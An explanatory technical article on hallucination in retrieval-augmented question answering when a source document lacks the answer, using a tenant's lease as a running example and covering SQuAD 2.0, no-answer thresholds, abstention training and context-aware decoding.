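# Reducing hallucination in generative question answering when the source document lacks the answer

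## Answering from a document that lacks the answer

A generative question answering system writes its answer word by word instead of copying a span of text from a document. Many of these systems first search for passages that look relevant, and a language model then writes the answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the passages given to the model along with the question are called its context.

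When the source documents lack the answer to a question, generated answers often contain material that the documents do not support. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) attributed this to searches that may return irrelevant documents and models that may add or distort content while writing. The two faults tend to occur together. When a search fails, the system can still avoid giving a false answer by telling the user that the documents do not contain the requested information.

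A tenant uploads a lease and asks, "What is the notice period?" The lease lists the rent and requires the landlord to return the deposit within 60 days, but it doesn't include a notice period. Thirty days is a common figure in leases and will have appeared many times in the model's training data.

### Two sources for every token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the question *q*, the context *c* and the tokens already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system then picks one, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling), appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the steps:

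p(y | q, c) = p(y₁ | q, c) × p(y₂ | q, c, y₁) × p(y₃ | q, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the context contains the answer. Suppose the model has already written "The notice period is". A duration almost has to come next, and two sources affect which one. The lease raises the probability of "60", the only number of days on the page, while the model's parametric knowledge (what training stored in its weights) raises the probability of "30". To state that the lease doesn't give the notice period, the model would have needed a different opening, such as "The lease does not", so the first few tokens strongly affect whether it reports the missing information.

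Researchers have mostly studied this competition in cases where the document and the model's memory directly disagree. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", asked for the capital, and recorded which answer each model favoured. Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of memorized answers. Wording mattered at least as much. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed that rate by 95 percentage points. The strength of the memory also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that the odds of following the context fell by 31–40% with each unit increase in a fact's log-popularity.

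In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model whose memory conflicts with the context must at least extract an answer from memory, extract another from the context, and choose which to output. They fine-tuned three fairly small models to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context", then looked for where this choice happens. In each model they found a single direction in the activations of one layer that switched the output between the two sources. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning.

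Unlike the documents in these experiments, the lease contains no competing answer, so "30 days" contradicts nothing in it. The only candidate it supplies, "60 days", is about something else. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) observes that models often give too little weight to the context and proposes amplifying its influence during decoding. That should help against "30 days", but it gives no obvious protection against "60 days", which comes from the context.

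### Guessing, misreading and abstaining

When a model is asked for the notice period in a lease that does not give one, the right response is to abstain by answering "The lease does not give a notice period." Answering "30 days" would be a guess from memory, while "60 days" would take a real figure from the lease and attach it to the wrong thing. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, built a small test around errors of this last kind, which he calls inference traps. In one case, the reference material stated that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same health-service entitlement as the main visa holder. It did not state whether paying the surcharge makes treatment free. A model can easily conclude, without support from the material, that the whole family gets free care.

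An answer can also mix these behaviours. For example, "The lease doesn't say, but it is usually 30 days" includes both an acknowledgement that the answer is missing and an answer. Mohammadi scores such a reply as an unsupported claim, under the rule that a hedge does not cancel the claim that follows it.

An answer is faithful if the given document supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. If a lease doesn't state the notice period and a model guesses 30 days, the guess is unfaithful even if local law makes it true. If the lease misprints the rent, an answer that repeats the misprint is faithful but false. Hallucination is the opposite of faithfulness, so it includes true answers that the document does not support. Much of this vocabulary comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study in which people checked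 one-sentence news summaries by the models of the day. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong.

Maynez and colleagues also separated two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones add material that is not there. By these definitions, "60 days" is intrinsic and "30 days" is extrinsic. Ji and colleagues kept the terms but defined them differently. In their version, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Both answers are then extrinsic, because no clause in the lease rules out a 60-day notice period. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) follows Ji's version and applies it even to true background knowledge, such as a correct remark about a goat breed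 that is not in the source.

*HalluLens* (2025) changed the definition again, defining extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. Under that definition, "30 days" is arguably not a hallucination at all, since the figure came from the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that differences in scores between benchmarks therefore partly reflect differences in how they define hallucination.

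### The table of outcomes

Suppose the tenant's copy is missing the page that sets the notice period at 30 days. A context is sufficient if it holds enough information to answer the question, so this copy is insufficient unless the page is restored. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) sort responses as correct, wrong or abstaining for both sufficient and insufficient contexts, which gives six outcomes.

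| Response | Sufficient context (page present) | Insufficient context (page missing) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "30 days" | Right response | Over-answering, though the figure is true |
| Wrong: "60 days" | Misreading | Over-answering, and the figure is false |
| Abstains | Over-abstention | Right response |

A model over-answers when it gives any answer despite insufficient context, and over-abstains when it declines to answer despite sufficient context. Most of the 39 models that Zhang and colleagues tested erred towards over-answering.

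Both columns are necessary, because a system that always abstains would score perfectly in the right-hand one. Adlakha and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of this problem in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3.5 abstained 98% of the time when the passage was irrelevant, but also 47% of the time when the passage contained the answer. For Llama-2 the figures were 98% and 58%. Newer models can do much better. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a similar instruction never withheld an answer that its material supported.

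### Scoring an answer as correct

Filling in the table requires a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The two standard measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Exact match scores an answer 1 if, ignoring punctuation and articles, it is identical to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the fraction of the answer's tokens that occur in the reference, and *R* is the fraction of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

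Both measures suit short copied spans but work badly for full sentences. Adlakha and colleagues give the example of a question about where the band One Direction is from, with the reference answer "London, England". The reply "One Direction are from London, England" scores 0 on exact match. Two of its six tokens match the reference, so P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.5. Four graduate students judged 1,200 model responses by hand, and 78% of the responses they accepted scored 0 on exact match.

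The problem is worse in the lease example, where F1 is higher for a false answer than for a true one. The false answer "60 days" shares one of its two tokens with the reference "30 days", so its F1 is 0.5. The true answer "The notice period in this lease is 30 days" has an F1 of only 0.4 because the extra words lower its precision. Neither measure shows whether "30 days" came from the document or from memory.

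Adlakha and colleagues therefore scored faithfulness separately, as the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the passage. They used this measure where the passage contained the answer, and there it tracked human judgment moderately well. On the incomplete lease, the answer "60 days" would get a perfect score because both tokens appear in the lease.

### Two standards for a good answer

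Some studies count an answer as correct if it is true, even when the source document doesn't contain it, and others don't. For example, a model might answer "30 days" when the page giving that figure is missing, and the figure might happen to be true. Their results are hard to compare without knowing which rule each study uses.

A document-only standard treats a correct answer drawn from the model's parametric knowledge as a failure. Zhang and colleagues count it as over-answering and track it as "internal knowledge leakage". In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead want a model to answer correctly whenever the document and its parametric knowledge together suffice, and to abstain otherwise. They rate responses as correct, abstaining or hallucinated, so only wrong answers count as hallucinations. The leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly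 when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues credit those responses, but the document-only standard would count them all as errors.

The document-only standard makes sense for the tenant, who asked about this particular lease. Notice periods vary between contracts, and a reader cannot tell which figures in an answer came from the lease. Adlakha and colleagues add that faithful systems are easier to keep current, since the operator only has to change the documents.

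The objection to answering only from the document is that it rejects good answers and repeats the errors of bad documents. Minder and colleagues describe a reader who asks first for the main argument of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it. The article should answer the first question, but a useful reply to the second has to draw on outside knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly concludes from experiments on conflicts between context and memory that blindly enforcing the context and trusting only memory can both do harm, depending on the task. Even Maynez and colleagues accepted hallucinations that were factual and improved a summary.

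Whether a model should answer from memory when the document lacks the answer probably depends on what the document is for. A lease sets the terms a tenant is asking about, so the model shouldn't use its memory to fill the gap. If a search engine fetched an encyclopedia passage for a trivia question, the passage is only one of several possible sources, and the model's memory can be another.

In practice, a sentence in the prompt often sets the standard, and it can change models' behaviour a great deal. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which six models received questions with a note that no facts were available. They scored an F1 of 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts and 0.299 with a permissive prompt. The low score is the desired result under the document-only standard, but a loss of right answers under the looser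 one.

Mohammadi found an equally large effect on three-part questions when the material covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

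The remaining failures were subtler. For example, a statement that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "No" in the answer. A stronger judge model found such added claims in 17% and 19% of the covered parts, compared with 2% and 8% for the first judge. The exact rates deserve little weight because the test has only 30 cases, all written by one person, but both judges found a drop in gap-filling.

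A prompt labeled "strict" may still give the model no way to abstain. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), the strict prompt makes the documents the primary source of truth even where they appear mistaken, while the soft prompt lets well-known facts override them. Both prompts address conflicts between the documents and the model's memory, but they ask for one answer and nothing else, so a model given the incomplete lease has no permitted way to abstain.

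### Teaching a model to abstain

Where a prompt is not enough, developers change the model itself, usually in one of three ways.

- **Fine-tuning** continues ordinary next-token training on chosen examples, such as the incomplete lease followed by "The lease does not give a notice period".
- **Preference training** uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the other. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, made such pairs cheaply by taking the chosen reply from a large model and the rejected one from a small model.
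- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers, scores each with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Each of these methods builds in one of the two standards. If the abstention is the chosen reply and "30 days" is the rejected one, the model learns the document-only rule. Under the looser standard, the labels would be swapped if 30 days is in fact correct.

The mix of training examples also matters. Joren and colleagues replaced some answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know", but the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning and found that more abstention examples reduced unsupported answers but made models abstain more often on answerable questions. When the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of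 checking the context. Training data therefore needs unanswerable questions that look just like the answerable ones.

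## SQuAD 2.0: unanswerable questions that look answerable

The original SQuAD, now usually called SQuAD 1.1, contains only questions that its paragraphs answer. A system can do well on it by picking the phrase that best fits the question, without checking that the paragraph supports that answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that look answerable but that the paragraphs do not answer, and released the combined dataset as SQuAD 2.0.

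Researchers could already make unanswerable questions automatically, but models spotted them too easily. One method pairs a question with another paragraph from the same article, but that paragraph often has little to do with the question. Another edits an answerable question by rule, swapping a name, a number or an adjective, which produces the same few patterns. Many automatic examples also lack a plausible wrong answer. If a question asks for a company and the passage mentions no company, a model can abstain without understanding either.

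Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted each unanswerable question to be relevant to its paragraph, and each paragraph to contain something of the type the question asks for. They showed crowdworkers a whole article and had them write up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph. The workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

One paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but it does name a law. A model that answers "Bald Eagle Protection Act" makes the same mistake as one that gives the tenant "60 days".

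To check that the human effort was worthwhile, the researchers trained and tested three models on each type of unanswerable question. The best F1 was 83.0 with mismatched paragraphs and 89.6 with rule-edited questions, but only 67.6 with the crowdworkers' questions.

### Why the paragraph has no answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions and sorted them by how they go wrong.

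| Type | What the paragraph says | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Some hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
| Antonym | Rainforests spread after the dinosaurs died out | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Swapped name, number or date | The third assessment report projected a sea-level rise | Asks how large a rise the fourth report projected | 21% |
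| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought a battle, then came back and held the city | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
| Other | Researchers concluded in 2011 that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |

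The remaining 7% were labelling errors, since the paragraph did answer the question.

Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, treats all six types as questions with an invalid premise. That seems too broad for the last type, because somebody did discover *Y. pestis*, but the name isn't in the paragraph.

The tenant's question is also of this last type, because leases normally have a notice period and this one leaves it out. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) classified 230 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 and found that only 16% were of this type, asking for information that the text could plausibly have contained. Another 21% had false premises, and 21% were nonsensical combinations of names, which Yatskar calls "entity salad". In QuAC, a dataset whose questioners could not see the article, missing information accounted for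 71% of the unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 therefore mostly tests whether a model detects that a question is confused, and less often whether it detects that a sensible question has no answer in the text.

### Scoring "no answer"

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0, for both exact match and F1. Answerable questions are scored as usual, so abstaining on them scores 0. Just under half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9.

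The strongest system in the 2018 experiments, DocQA with ELMo word representations, scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1. After training on SQuAD 2.0, the same design scored 66.3 on that dataset's test set, where people scored 89.5. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the crowdworker had marked as a decoy. People who got these questions wrong chose the decoy about as often.

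The scoring rule also determines how cautious a system should be. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and let *f* be the F1 that the system can expect if it is answerable. Abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*f*, so the system should answer when

u < f / (1 + f)

If *f* is 0.9, the cut-off is about 0.47, so a system tuned for this benchmark will answer even when it estimates a 45% chance that no answer exists. The tenant might prefer more caution, because acting on a false notice period could be worse than having to look it up.

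### The no-answer threshold

Most systems at the time were extractive, meaning they answered by copying a span of text from the paragraph. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's widely used text-encoding model, describes a simple way to let such a system abstain.

1. The model reads the question and paragraph together and turns each token *i* into a vector *Tᵢ*.
2. It scores every possible span. Training produces one vector, *S*, for recognizing where answers start and another, *E*, for recognizing where they end. The score of the span from token *i* to token *j* is *S·Tᵢ* + *E·Tⱼ*, and the reader keeps the span with the highest score.
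3. It computes a score for having no answer. Every input begins with a special marker, whose vector is *C*. During training, the "answer" to an unanswerable question starts and ends at this marker, so the no-answer score is *S·C* + *E·C*.
4. It compares the two scores and gives the best span only if

best span score > no-answer score + τ

The developers choose the threshold τ by trying different values on a separate development set and keeping the one that gives the highest F1. Suppose "60 days" scores 9.1 for the tenant's question and the no-answer score is 8.4. The reader answers "60 days" if τ = 0 but abstains if τ = 1, because the span would then have to score above 9.4.

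Raising τ reduces over-answering but increases over-abstention, and it cannot make the reader better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. The best value depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested models that abstained when the predicted probability of "unanswerable" exceeded a tuned threshold, which worked slightly better than always taking the most probable outcome. They suggest that the threshold may have helped because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with about half of the test questions. An operator whose users ask a different mix of questions would need to tune the threshold again.

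### Clues in the wording

A model could score high on SQuAD 2.0 partly by recognizing how crowdworkers phrase unanswerable questions. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". In the four other datasets they examined, the shares ranged from 6% to 48%.

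They then negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 repeated the original answer less than 3% of the time, whereas models trained on the other datasets repeated it 48–94% of the time. Given its training data, the SQuAD 2.0 model had probably just learned to abstain whenever a question contained a negation, although the result alone looks like careful reading.

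The more words an unanswerable question shared with its paragraph, the fewer of the five models correctly abstained. Sen and Saffari also report that the SQuAD 2.0 model still scored an F1 of 49.5 when they deleted the questions. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because half of the questions in that test set are unanswerable and a model that always abstained would score about 50.

A more direct test trains a classifier to predict answerability from the question alone. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found that such a classifier was right on 63% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, where guessing would get 50%. A strong reader model that was also given the paragraph got 94%. The wording of a question therefore provides some clue to whether it is answerable, but it can't account for most of the reader's accuracy above chance. A later benchmark, PFaithBench, removes this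 clue by using the same question with and without its evidence.

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also did poorly on other datasets. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD 2.0 model scored an F1 of 48.7 on questions from Google searches, compared with 73.5 for a model trained on those questions. Yatskar saw a similar gap on QuAC, where a SQuAD 2.0 model scored 34.3 and a model trained on QuAC scored 60.6. But a model he trained on SQuAD 2.0 first and then on QuAC reached 62.6, so some of what it learned from SQuAD 2.0 was useful.

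### Questions that people really ask

The search questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia articles. TyDi QA pairs Wikipedia articles with questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. In both datasets, the people asking did not know the answer and had not seen the article. Annotators later looked for a paragraph that answered each question and found none for half or more of the training questions.

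Asai and Choi examined 800 of these unanswerable cases to find out why. Among the 450 from Natural Questions, 38% were too vague or garbled to answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album". A quarter asked for a simple fact that the article lacked, such as a television season's DVD release date. Another 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave, and 6% needed facts from several places. Annotators had overlooked an answer in 8% of cases. Only 3% of the questions had a false premise, a flaw Yatskar found in a fifth of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

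Missing facts were the main cause in the 350 TyDi QA cases, accounting for 50–74% of cases in each of the five languages. Often the answer was in a different Wikipedia article, so the search had chosen the wrong document.

The reader model that Asai and Choi tested correctly classified 82.5% of Natural Questions examples as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 94% on SQuAD 2.0. Part of this gap comes from the labels, since two human annotators agreed only 79% of the time. The model also erred more often on questions that asked for a missing fact, wrongly treating 24% of them as answerable, compared with 7% of garbled questions. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", it answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence, taking the name from an article about a different song, "My Life".

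Contracts and policies raise similar problems. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, showed crowdworkers the app-store pages of 35 mobile apps, but not the apps' privacy policies, and asked what they would want to know about their privacy. Legal experts then studied the 573 questions that the policies could not answer.

About 4% of the questions were incomprehensible. Of the rest, half were questions that a privacy policy could be expected to answer. A third concerned privacy but were outside the scope of a policy, such as whether the company had ever had a breach, and 17% were unrelated to privacy, such as how much space the app takes up. A third of the questions within scope were too vague or ambiguous. When a question was clear and within scope, the usual problem was that the policy in question didn't mention something that other policies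 do.

Multiplying these shares shows that roughly three in ten of the unanswerable questions were like the tenant's. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a system should treat the different causes differently, and "the document does not say" is a poor reply to many of the other questions. The system should ask for clarification when a question is vague, and it should tell someone asking about past breaches that a privacy policy is the wrong place to look.

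### From copying answers to writing them

Some questions in Natural Questions count as unanswerable only because the task requires the answer to be a single paragraph or span. Asai and Choi recommended letting models write answers from the evidence instead, so that they could combine facts and explain. Letting models write answers also removed a safeguard, because an extractive reader can choose the wrong words but always takes them from the document.

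*Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a model generated answers that were not in the retrieved text. The model, based on BART-large, received 100 retrieved passages for each question. On Natural Questions, 6.2% of its answers appeared nowhere in those passages, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the figure was 11.2%. In one case the passages contained "turbo-electric transmission" and the model wrote "guitar-electric transmission". In another, it gave the number of Cracker Barrel restaurants as 639, a figure from its training data, although the number in the passage was 645.

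Xu and colleagues call every answer that doesn't appear word for word in the passages a hallucination, but this is only a rough check. It can flag a fair paraphrase, and "60 days" would pass it, just as it passes the token-overlap measure of faithfulness. When they deleted every answer that was not in the passages, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 80.0% to 76.6%, so some of the deleted answers had been correct.

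A better remedy was to replace those answers with copied text. As a generative model writes, its attention weights show which input tokens it is drawing on most. Xu and colleagues started the copied span at the token with the most weight when the model wrote the first word of its answer, and ended it at the token with the most weight when it wrote the last. Falling back on this span raised accuracy to 80.5%, but they measured this only on questions whose passages contained a correct answer. The method always produces an answer, so it would give the tenant a phrase from the lease and never report that the notice period is missing.

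Generative models also lack the extractive reader's ready-made no-answer score, and can abstain only by writing a sentence such as "I don't know".

*CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) tested how often they do so. The dataset contains 4,946 questions from Natural Questions, with reference answers of two or three sentences. For the 2,391 unanswerable questions, the researchers chose a random passage from the Wikipedia article that came with the question.

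| Model, given one passage | Unanswerable test questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% |
| Llama-13B-chat | 27.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% |
| FLAN-T5-Large, fine-tuned on CLAPNQ | 86.8% |

These models are old, but their ranking is still informative. Random passages from the right article resemble the mismatched paragraphs that Rajpurkar and colleagues had found too easy in 2018. GPT-4 nevertheless answered almost four out of five of these questions, while a far smaller model learned from examples to abstain on most of them. This is probably because nothing in GPT-4's training or prompt had made abstaining the normal response to an unhelpful passage. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 was so much worse at reading.

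The fine-tuned model was also fragile, and its abstention rate fell from 86.8% to 45.9% when it received three passages from a search engine instead of one chosen passage. Some of that drop was justified, because the search sometimes found the answer. In a small human check, five of ten supposedly unanswerable questions had relevant passages among the search results. Even the random passages occasionally contained an answer.

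### Current models on SQuAD 2.0

GPT-3.5 had an exact match score of 18% on SQuAD 2.0. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested newer models on 10,000 questions from the dataset, about half of them unanswerable. The required output format explicitly allowed the models to abstain by returning an empty list.

| Model | Exact match | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4% | 28.9% |
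| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | 94.2% | 5.4% |

On the official leaderboard, which uses a separate hidden test set, people score 86.8% and the best system scores 90.9%. Claude and Gemini had a carefully optimized prompt but no training on the task. They declined to answer only about 3% of the answerable questions, and most of their other errors on those questions were answers worded differently from the reference. Newer models have since replaced both.

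Even Claude's and Gemini's over-answering may be mostly due to incorrect labels. Sekharan and colleagues asked another model, gpt-6-luna, to judge each answer against its question and passage, without telling it that the dataset labelled the question unanswerable. It judged 90% of Claude's supposedly wrong answers and 92% of Gemini's to be complete and supported by the passage. If its judgements were correct, each model gave a bad answer to only about 1% of the questions labelled unanswerable.

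A judge model can also accept a plausible wrong answer, and Sekharan and colleagues do not treat its verdicts as proof of labelling errors. The judge accepted Claude's answers to 8% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini's answers to 10%. These rates are close to those from earlier manual checks, in which Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7% of their sample was answerable after all and Yatskar put the share at 11%.

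If those estimates are right, a perfect reader would answer at least 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable. The fine-tuned Llama model answered only 5.4%, so its record score probably comes partly from learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

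## Context-aware decoding: weighting the document against memory

Context-aware decoding changes how the system picks each token and, unlike fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shi and colleagues designed it for documents that contradict a model's memory. In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the 2023 model LLaMA answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

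### Running the model twice

At each step, the system runs the model once with the document and once with the question alone. Both runs continue the same partly written answer, and each gives every possible next token a probability, here called p_with and p_without. The ratio p_with / p_without measures how much the document raised or lowered a token's chances. Context-aware decoding multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power α:

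new probability ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

The sign ∝ means that the system then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into (1 + α) log p_with − α log p_without. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, using the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total. Within one run, a logit differs from the log-probability by the same constant for every token, and the rescaling cancels that constant. The rule therefore becomes

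new probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) · logit_with − α · logit_without]

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values favour tokens that the document makes more likely. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 where the document contradicted the model's memory.

The method requires no training, and the second run takes little compute because its prompt omits the document. But it requires access to the model's logits, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

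### Documents that contradict memory

The main test used NQ-Swap, a dataset made from Natural Questions questions whose answer is a name or similar entity. In each supporting passage, the answer is replaced with another entity. One altered passage says that Paige O'Hara, instead of Gwendoline Christie, plays Captain Phasma in Star Wars. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the substitute. The table gives exact match scores on NQ-Swap and on the original passages.

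| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary decoding | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Original passages, ordinary decoding | Original passages, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| OPT-30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

Context-aware decoding almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap. Larger OPT models gained more than smaller ones, which suggests that they had relied more on memory. The method also removed invented details from summaries. When summarizing an article about the death of the Irish actor Pat Lally, ordinary decoding added that he was 82, while context-aware decoding included only information from the article.

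FLAN-T5 was the only model family that lost accuracy on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its training, which had included Natural Questions, but later tests suggest a more general cause. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tested the method on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised their average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' memory, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. F1 on NQ-Swap rose by only 5.5 points, from 56.9 to 62.4, because these models already answered from the altered passages more often than LLaMA did.

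The losses follow from the formula. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 both with and without the passage, while the passage raises a wrong answer from 0.001 to 0.05. With α = 1, each answer's probability with the passage is multiplied by the ratio of its probabilities with and without it. The right answer's ratio is 1, so its weight stays at 0.9. The wrong answer's ratio is 50, so its weight becomes 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, making it the most likely output.

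*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a case that fits this pattern. A passage stated that the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey in 1960 and 1980. When asked for the year, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "1960" under ordinary sampling, but over-abstained under context-aware decoding, answering "not provided".

### What happens when the lease has no notice period

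Every NQ-Swap passage contains the answer that counts as correct, so success there is little evidence of how the method handles documents that lack the answer, which Shi and colleagues did not test. A footnote in their paper covers the simplest case, in which the document has no effect on the model's next-token probabilities. Every ratio is then 1, so the rule changes nothing, whatever the value of α. If the model would have guessed "30 days" without a document, it would still guess "30 days" after the tenant uploaded a completely irrelevant one.

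The lease is harder because it is relevant and contains a tempting wrong figure. The probabilities in the first two rows below are invented, and each answer is treated as a single token.

| | "30 days" | "60 days" | "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lease | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| With the lease | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

For "60 days", the calculation is 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.10) = 0.90. The other two answers get 0.32 and 0.225, and dividing by the total of 1.445 gives the last row. Context-aware decoding reduces the probability of the guess from memory, but it doubles that of the misreading and halves that of the correct abstention. Lowering α doesn't help much, since "60 days" becomes the most likely answer once α exceeds about 0.22.

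The formula favors "60 days" because adding the lease tripled that answer's probability, and it doesn't account for the fact that the number refers to the deposit. It penalizes "Not stated" because the model is already likely to abstain without the lease, and adding the lease makes abstaining less likely.

The effect on abstention depends on the starting probabilities. If the model without the lease had given "30 days" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other answers 0.1, the rule would have raised "60 days" and "Not stated" to 0.45 each. Context-aware decoding can therefore make abstention more or less likely, whether or not the document contains the answer.

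### Telling both runs that they may abstain

One remedy is to add an instruction such as "If the lease does not give the answer, say so," but the subtraction can cancel much of its effect if both runs receive it. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed this on questions about images, for a closely related method that compares a model's predictions for the original image with those for a blurred or noisy version.

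Without an abstention instruction, nine models abstained only 3 times in 21,816 attempts to name the dish in a photograph. When both runs received the instruction, it usually affected the degraded-image run more. This makes sense, because abstaining is more appropriate when the image is hard to make out. Subtracting the degraded-image run then penalizes abstention. This pattern appeared in about three quarters of the cases where an abstention and a specific answer were both still candidates.

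The lease example works the same way. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "Not stated" to 0.6 when the model has the lease and to 0.9 when it doesn't. The numbers in the first two rows are again invented.

| | "30 days" | "60 days" | "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, with the lease | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Instruction, without the lease | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
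| Instruction-preserving decoding, α = 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Ordinary decoding would have abstained correctly here, but context-aware decoding answers "60 days".

Putting the instruction only in the run with the original image causes the opposite problem, because the rule then multiplies the instruction's effect by 1 + α. Under this setting, one model abstained on about three quarters of all the food photographs, often without good reason.

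Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead use three runs. They start from the prediction made with the image and the instruction, and adjust it using two runs that lack the instruction:

score = log p(image, instruction) + α [log p(image) − log p(degraded image)]

The instruction now counts once, whatever the value of α. On one model, LLaVA-Mistral, this kept about twice as many justified abstentions as giving the instruction to both runs, with the same number of correct answers.

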